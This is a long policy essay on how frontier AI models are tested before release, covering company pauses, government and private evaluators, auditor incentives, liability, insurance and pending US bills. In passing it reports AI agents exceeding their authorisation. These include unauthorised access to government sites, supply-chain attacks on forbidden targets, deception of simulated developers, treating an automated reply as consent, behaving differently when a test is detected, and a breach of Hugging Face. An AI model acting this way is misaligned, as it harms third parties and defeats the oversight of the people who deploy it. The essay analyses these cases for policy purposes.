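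OpenAI began a broader pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes the pause to several security failures, including unauthorised access to government websites and the training agent's contact with an outside chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. At the beginning of December it was unclear whether OpenAI had fully resumed this work. AISI published test results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December, but they don't show when OpenAI trained it.

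Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cite this pause as evidence of the company's commitment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports them as saying that the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind their competitors.

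The cost was probably real, but OpenAI had stronger reasons to pause here than it would have after a worrying misuse test, because it bears a much larger share of the harm when its own agents cause it. If they break into another company, investigators can identify OpenAI and the victim can demand compensation. Harm done by an unknown criminal using a model may never be traced to the company that built it.

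OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. The tests checked alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and OpenAI acted on the results before the public had access. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for paying customers, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to drop the release.

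In November, Anthropic announced a training delay and a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Amodei, neither followed a particular test or incident. Scripps News reports that the company assigned technical staff to safety and security work during the delay. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI for research on future models. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so no such promise was in place when it paused. How much it gives up by pausing will depend on which models it counts as new, since it had continued to release updates to Mythos and Fable during the autumn.

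## Do outside testers make the results more reliable?

OpenAI rated its own model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic judged its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, to be below its threshold for novel biological weapons. An outside tester can show that a company has misjudged its model, but usually only by running tests the company didn't. Suppose a company's tests miss half of all dangerous abilities. If an outside team also misses half, for unrelated reasons, the two together miss a quarter. If the outside team uses the same question sets and tools, the two together still miss half, and the second test confirms little more than that the company reported its scores honestly.

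### Who decides what testers see

In Britain and the US, companies generally decide whether outsiders may test an unreleased model. AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements, and as of June 2026 Congress had never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, describes CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI said it had completed about 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but officials did not name the models. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it evaluate models itself.

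Outside testers don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek published no cyber or biological tests of V4, so AISI's test supplied information that the developer had not.

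For closed models, the company also largely controls how long testers have. Some testers told Axios they get only days. That may be enough to run an existing cyber range. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, and testers can run several attempts at once. But so short a period leaves little time to study the failures, improve the tools and try again. An eight-week laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' would not fit into even a generous testing period before release.

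Testers also need a version of the model that suits the test. For the capability test on its hardest range, AISI used OpenAI's models without their normal safeguards. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic asked the US government, AISI and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards, which requires leaving them on.

Testers who remove a model's safeguards become responsible for containing it, and a government tester can have the same kind of accident as a company. AISI has disclosed an incident in which agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack.

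### Who may publish

AISI publishes some of its findings under its own name. CAISI has published less about the American companies' unreleased models, though it and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A private tester's freedom to publish depends on its agreement with the company. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

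Outside testers often publish their results after the model is released. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI announced that the model had solved the hardest range. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI may have known the result in time to act on it, but customers and other companies did not.

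A late result can still help defenders. In response to AISI's announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

AISI's public work covers cyber much better than biology. From January to October 2026, it published blog posts evaluating the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but no comparable post about a named frontier model's biological abilities. It may well have tested biological abilities and reported the results privately, since the details can help an attacker. Readers therefore have much less evidence for checking a company's biological claims.

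### Do testers have to please the companies?

Lawrence Chan complained in Axios in July that testers must stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. A tester who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, or to spend the available days on questions the company would like answered, and outsiders would rarely notice either.

AISI has published at least one result unfavorable to OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 it reported on whether GPT-6 Astra, in simulated security work, attacked only the targets it had permission to attack. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the permitted scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not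 to* (2026). Astra also deceived simulated software developers. It still occasionally attacked forbidden targets after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions.

These figures don't predict how often the public version of Astra would do this. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal might have stopped some of the attacks, but it is still dangerous to leave a model unsupervised if it treats an automatic reply as consent.

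OpenAI's own figures had favoured Astra. At launch, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the less flattering outside findings, though OpenAI did describe them in the system card. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a model can stay within limits in one kind of test and exceed them in another. But a customer who read only the announcement would have thought Astra was clearly the better-behaved model, when AISI's test shows that this depends on the task.

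AISI's report concerned what a model does on its own initiative, so it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI stops criminals from misusing Astra. It is relevant to Chan's complaint, though. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn, so AISI evidently did not lose its access by publishing the September findings. A small private firm may have more to fear. OpenAI would attract attention from ministers and the press if it shut out the British government's testers, but it could simply stop inviting a firm with ten employees.

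### The June order and its secret framework

The US government set up a more formal arrangement in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a summary by the law firm Skadden, set out how it should work:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models.
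2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government, before any broad release.

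The order covers only cyber ability and sets up no equivalent process for biology. It also expressly bars the use of its provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty, but Levi and colleagues warn that it may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or trusted partner status.

Keeping the tests classified prevents companies from training their models on the questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a public test, the companies may have trained their models on it. But secrecy about the standard, and about whether a model met it, keeps the public from judging whether the government tested well.

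Officials finished the framework at the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it. The White House does not appear to have released it since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose whether a company took part.

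Outsiders learn about participation mostly from the companies. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". His statement is good evidence that a review took place, but it doesn't show how long the review lasted, what the government found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. A company that received a worrying result and released the model anyway could truthfully say the same.

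### Does the White House already approve releases?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a Senate bill requiring approval for advanced models would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. They make the claim in passing and offer no evidence for it there. Two cases from June show why someone might believe it.

The first is GPT-5.6, which the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release in stages, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although it had reportedly used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to test the model and concluded that it was below the company's highest cyber threshold. About 20 customers received access at first. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release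 over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

Published accounts differ on how much control this gave the government. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the administration approved the first customers. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports only that OpenAI shared the customers' details with the authorities. Altman's public comment supports ABC's account. He said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and said it should not become the normal way to release a model.

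In the other case, the government issued a legal order on 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and its own employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations.

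The directive gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the demonstration the company saw had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company told Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, that suspending models on such grounds would stop practically every new frontier release.

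Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it had some independent support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the dispute and found no risk beyond those other public models also pose. He criticized the decision, and the government may have had information he lacked, so his review doesn't settle whether officials were right.

The Fable 5 case shows that the government can use other laws to stop a model, despite the order's promise of no licensing. In that sense, "voluntary" testing takes place under a threat. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the government intervened after Anthropic released the model. Under an approval system, by contrast, Anthropic would have needed a decision before release, and approval would normally have protected the company from a sudden reversal over a problem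 the testers could have found.

Hashim and colleagues' description is therefore close to the truth for June, when officials influenced who could use the newest models of two leading companies. It is unclear whether it still fit in December. OpenAI submitted Astra under the finished framework and then released it, but nobody outside knows whether the government could have refused. There is also no public evidence that officials have approved every later release or that every developer must ask for approval.

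Officials' power to stop releases unpredictably also has mixed effects on testing. A company may test more thoroughly so that it can answer officials' questions. But it gains less from a good result if officials may suspend the model anyway, for reasons they don't explain. It would have a stronger reason to test if it knew in advance what standard it had to meet.

### The auditors under the White House Accord

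Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers both biology and cyber, on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company commits to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

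Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than finding out what a model can do. A filter meant to catch 80% of dangerous requests operates as intended if it catches 80%, however much harm the remaining 20% could cause.

The company chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counts this as an advantage in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* because it avoids slow, rigid government licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. That is possible in principle, but the Accord contains no penalties, and vague promises are hard to enforce. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reports that President Trump said the companies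 would be "policing each other".

The administration has since added dates for the companies to act. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), in October it created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy and are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The group met the six companies on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027, and the companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by the same date.

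A deadline makes it easier to check whether a company has kept its promise to hire an auditor by the end of the year. But four weeks is a short time to find one that understands both frontier models and biological weapons, so a company in a hurry may choose a firm it already works with. Another problem is that the auditor may start a month before the minimum standards are in place, and the companies are writing those standards for themselves. A good auditor could use that month to argue for better standards, if its contract allows it.

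### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for the old problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit. The state required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and compared them with the rest over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

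The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the factories in the new system, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians then visited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors.

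The factories' average emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but meaningful drop given how much emissions varied between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, and they had a strong incentive to, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, on factories far above the limit. Since the trial introduced the changes as a package, it can't show how much each one would have achieved alone.

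The table compares the trial with the Accord.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Factory | Random draw | AI company |
| Who pays? | Factory | Central fund | No independent fund |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Yes, for a random sample | No requirement |
| Who sets the limit? | The state | The state | AI company |
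| What can follow a bad result? | Fines or closure | Fines or closure | No penalty in the Accord |

The Accord resembles the failed system in the first two rows. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few testers are qualified, some of them also sell other services to AI companies, and every new tester has to learn how the company's systems work. But even choosing at random among four acceptable firms would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient one. Central payment looks easier. The companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and someone else could hire the testers. AISI already works somewhat like this, since taxpayers fund it and the companies don't choose its staff, although they can still refuse to give it a model.

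Back-checks transfer less well to AI testing. A second technician who measures the same chimney should get a similar reading, but a second AI tester may miss the same ability as the first, for the same reason. Suppose that an auditor gains 1 from a false pass, because it pleases the client, and loses 8 if anyone finds out. If a second team rechecks a fifth of the results and catches every false pass among them, the auditor's expected loss from a false pass is 1.6, which is more than the gain. If the second team catches only half of them, the expected loss falls to 0.8, and the auditor does better by giving the false pass. AI back-checkers would therefore need more time and better tools than the first team, or would need to recheck a larger share of the results.

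Most of the error in the Gujarat trial came from auditors who could have measured correctly but had a reason not to. AI testers have that reason too, but they also find it hard to work out what a model can do. Changing who pays them wouldn't remove that difficulty, since biology experiments, for example, would take just as long. The trial therefore supports having an independent party choose and pay testers to correct biased reports, but it gives much less reason to expect better results from honest testers who fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

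### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month, the news agency ANI reported. Sanger describes this arrangement as a part of the Accord that goes further than the promises of 2023, but the four layers of the published Accord mention only an external auditor or evaluator, who need not work on the premises. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI may therefore have promised less than his account suggests.

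An evaluator inside a company could see what an ordinary outside tester can't, including models still in training, tests the company ran but didn't publish, and staff arguments over whether a result should delay a release. This would help with the problem Dye identified, because the evaluator would know which tests the company had run. Inside access would also help with models that a company uses only internally, which a tester who waits for a release may never see.

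Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their investigation gives some idea of how useful such access is. But OpenAI had already admitted the breach and wanted to understand it. A company will be less welcoming to an evaluator who, a week before an important release, finds a problem that nobody outside the company knows about.

Sanger writes that the idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The agency selects and employs them, and a government can object to individuals but can't replace them with its own staff. If an AI company selects, pays and can dismiss its evaluators, they are more like the old Gujarat auditors, though they have better access. Evaluators who work alongside the company's staff for months may also come to like them and be reluctant to embarrass them.

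Outside testers would be more convincing if a body independent of the company appointed them for a fixed term, paid them, and replaced them from time to time. They would also need to be free to report a serious finding to the government without the company's permission, and to publish at least a statement that they disagree with the company's conclusions. A company can reasonably ask them to keep trade secrets and dangerous biological details confidential, but it has no comparable reason to stop them from telling the public that it left a bad result out of its system card.

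## What would give companies stronger reasons to test?

Independent testers can't examine a model that its developer never submits. In the invented example, a company without rivals skips the test if it bears less than 12.5% of the harm, and a company that could lose customers to a rival skips it if it bears less than 27.5%. Laws, insurers and customers can change the figures that determine those thresholds, but some of the obvious changes would lead to more tests without making anyone safer.

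### A duty to test before release

A legal duty to test penalizes companies that release untested models. A company that bears 10% of the harm earns 92 by skipping the test and 90 by testing, so an expected penalty of a little over 2 would make testing the better choice. If officials catch only one in four companies that skip the test, the fine has to be more than 8.

This company adds safeguards when it finds a danger, because they save it more than they cost. A company that bears only 5% of the harm would run the compulsory test, ignore a bad result and release the model. The table shows that company's most profitable choice under different rules, assuming perfect enforcement.

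| Rule | Company's choice | Value to company | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release untested | 96 | 20 |
| Must fix any danger it finds | Release untested | 96 | 20 |
| Must test | Test, ignore a bad result | 91 | 15 |
| Must test and fix any danger it finds | Test, add safeguards if needed | 90 | 90 |

A duty to test leaves society slightly worse off here unless the company must also act on the result.

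The quality of the test matters too. The company that bears 10% of the harm earns 92.5 from the quick test that finds half of all dangers. If the law accepts either test, the company will choose the quick one, and the model will be worth 56.5 to society instead of 90. Gujarat's pollution audits were inaccurate even though they were compulsory. There is little direct evidence from AI because the European Commission could not enforce its testing rules until August 2026.

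A compulsory waiting period could reduce what a company loses by testing, because it would remove the advantage of releasing first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's outline for a law, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to develop their successors. If a similar wait applied before public release, a company would lose nothing extra by testing during it, and the threshold in the race would fall from 27.5% to 8.75%. However, the wait would also delay harmless models.

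Some legislators prefer a duty to report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Without a duty to test for such capabilities, this rule gives a company a reason not to look for them, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's disclosure models.

### Liability, and protection for companies that test

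Liability makes a company bear more of the harm its model causes, but only when victims can identify the model. If courts award full compensation and victims trace one attack in ten, the company bears about 10% of the harm, which is too little to make it test. Double damages would raise the share to 20%, which is enough to make a company test only if it has no rivals.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Hacking by a company's own agents is easier to trace than an attack by an anonymous criminal, so these bills would probably do more to prevent another Hugging Face breach than to encourage tests for biological misuse.

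A broader option is to punish companies for failing to take reasonable care, so that they could not escape a penalty by staying ignorant of a danger. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would be hard to decide what counts as reasonable, because specialists disagree about which tests are good enough.

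Liability could also discourage testing, because a company that fears lawsuits may avoid tests whose results a plaintiff could use. Legislators could protect companies that test in good faith, but full immunity after testing would remove the financial reason to spend 25 on safeguards. A company would then test, leave the danger in place and claim its protection. The model would be worth 15 to society, even if the same company would have tested and added safeguards without the immunity. Any protection should therefore depend on the company fixing the dangers it finds.

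Another approach is to keep test reports out of lawsuits for damages without shielding the company itself. American law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, although plaintiffs can still use factual evidence about the accident. A similar rule for AI testing would let testers write candidly. But victims would find it harder to prove what a company knew, so the company would pay for a somewhat smaller share of the harm it causes.

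Protecting auditors from lawsuits is harder to justify. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. This might attract firms to a new and risky business. But an auditor with this immunity, paid by the company it audits, has less reason to search hard for dangers. The sponsor's summary of the July bill doesn't mention the immunity.

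### Making companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the promises it writes in its safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased models' weights and incident response. The company can decide how much to promise on each subject.

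SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the roughly $64 million that a week's delay might cost Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow penalties of $1 million per violation per day, or $7 million for a weeklong violation. A company that considered only money could still prefer to skip the test and pay the penalty, though an official finding that it broke the law would also hurt its reputation.

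Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law was the cause. Anthropic gave other reasons, and companies evidently weaken their promises without legal pressure too, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about rivals in early 2025, before California passed the law.

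Companies would have a stronger reason to test if someone else set the minimum requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would set them for companies' frameworks. If the requirements included capability tests with documented elicitation and safeguard tests by outsiders, every company would have to promise at least those tests.

### Insurance and government purchasing

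An insurer can give a company a reason to test by charging more for an untested model. Suppose a company bears 15% of the harm, and its expected loss from an untested release is 12, compared with 10 for testing and any safeguards, so it tests. If an insurer then covers the whole loss for the same premium whether or not the company tests, the company no longer has a reason to test. It has one again if the insurer charges 12 more for an untested model.

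Insurance in this case only preserves an incentive that liability had already created. It can add to that incentive if the company couldn't pay for a disaster, because an insurer can pay more. US nuclear operators, for example, must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund, although the law caps their liability. A similar scheme could help with biological risks, where a company can lose no more than it is worth.

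Insurers sometimes inspect what they cover, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began doing with boilers in the 1860s. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which precautions worked, but no insurer has a comparable record of AI-assisted outbreaks. Without one, an insurer might guess at the premium, accept an easy test as proof of safety or exclude the largest losses from the policy.

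Governments could also refuse to buy models from companies that skip tests. A contract that adds more than 2 to the profit from testing is enough to persuade a company that bears 10% of the harm and has no rivals. In the race, a company that bears 20% of the harm needs a contract that adds more than 6. No study has measured how such purchasing conditions affect AI testing. A company might test only the version it sells to the government and release an untested one to everyone else, so the condition should cover all its frontier models. Officials who depend on a company's models may be reluctant to stop buying them.

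### Public funding for shared tests

Shared tests make testing less expensive, but covering the testers' fees isn't enough. In the race, making the test free lowers the threshold only from 27.5% to 25%, because most of what a company loses by testing comes from delay. Cutting the loss from delay from 15 to 5 lowers the threshold to 15%. Public money therefore does more good if it pays for tests that are ready before a company finishes its model, and for enough staff to run them immediately.

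Cyber ranges suit this approach well because they cost far more to build than to run, so it makes little sense for every company to build its own. In biology, a public laboratory could continuously run trials with human participants and add new models as they appear. Results would still arrive weeks late, but nobody would have to start a trial from scratch after every release.

A proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), combines funding and accreditation for testers. It objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This claim overlooks testing by government institutes but fairly describes most private testing. A clearinghouse could pay testers without letting companies choose the most lenient ones.

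If every company uses the same test, though, they will all miss the same dangers, and leaked questions could end up in several companies' training data. Some of the money should therefore go to teams that use different methods. A levy on the companies could pay for this work, since the largest can easily afford it.

### Agreements between rivals

In the race, both companies would gain from an agreement to test, but either could earn more by breaking it while the other keeps it. If the other company notices and also stops testing, the company that broke the agreement gains 6 on one release and loses 6 on each later one. An agreement can therefore last if the companies expect to keep competing and can check on each other. It is weakest when one company believes the next model will give it a permanent lead.

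*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for rivals to cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a threshold. Testing a rival's model can reveal problems that its developer's own staff all overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot that focused on alignment but also examined whether the models would cooperate with misuse.

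The legal obstacle to companies agreeing on testing is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead discusses four concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. An agreement on how to score a cyber test raises few of these concerns. An agreement that no company will release a model until all have finished testing is legally riskier, because it keeps products off the market and may reveal the companies' release plans.

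A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could distinguish their case by agreeing only on a minimum test and continuing to compete on price and quality, but a court might decide that a joint delay restricts competition more broadly.

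Companies can be put off even lawful cooperation when they are unsure what competition law allows. US competition agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but these applied only until 2024. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination are legal. The Justice Department can help with a specific plan by reviewing the proposed agreement and saying whether it intends to challenge it. Congress could also create a narrow exemption for safety testing. An exemption that let companies agree on release dates in private would be too broad, because they could use it to protect their profits. A law that sets the same test for every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

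### The chemical industry's code without sanctions

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association set no explicit penalties for failing to do so. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution.

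They used government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business, to see whether members' facilities improved faster than those of other chemical companies. They found no evidence of this, and some of their estimates suggest that members improved more slowly.

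Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and heavier polluters were more likely to join. The programme might also have encouraged non-members to improve, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for companies' reasons for joining and got a worse result, with members' plants producing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

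The same two researchers reached a more encouraging result in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion stops production and injures the company's own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, a voluntary AI code would do more to stop a company's agents from escaping during tests than to get the company to test for misuse by strangers.

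Responsible Care covered a mature industry with public emissions records. An AI code would have fewer members to watch, which would make cheating easier to punish, but there are no comparable public records for AI companies. To avoid the same result, the code would need published evidence that members had run the tests and a penalty, such as expulsion, for those that hadn't.

### The federal bills in December 2026

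Members of Congress disagree on who should test and when the government may stop a release. Three House proposals show the range.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks? | Names cyber and biological risks? | Can the government block release? | When would duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | A licensed private verifier hired by the developer | Both | Yes, by emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | After rulemaking; three main sets of rules have 180-day deadlines |
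| SAFE AI Act, outlined on 19 November | Outside reviewers | The announcement mentions hacking but not biology | Yes, if the danger is serious and immediate | No date announced |
| American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Both | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | After the Commerce Department writes regulations |

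The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require all developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on each new model. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need a verifier to assess their risks continuously. The summary doesn't mention any requirement that the verifier finish a test before release.

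The verifier would assess whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a low standard. In the invented example, the untested model is worth 20 to society after subtracting the expected harm, so it would pass, even though testing would raise its value to 90. A better standard would require the company to take every precaution that prevents harm worth more than the precaution costs.

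If a verifier believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the government within 72 hours. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order in court. This process protects companies better than the sudden order against Claude Fable 5 did, but a model can need more testing long before anyone can prove a catastrophe is imminent.

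Trahan is revising the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, her November summary describes a version that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force, and the revised text had not appeared by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her, had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes would alter who tests for misuse.

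The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have published an outline and are still seeking comments on the text. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and states could adopt stronger rules. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing.

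The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a test before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and after major changes. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has long experience of cyber operations but would need help with biology. An eight-week laboratory trial would leave only four of the 60 days for setup and analysis.

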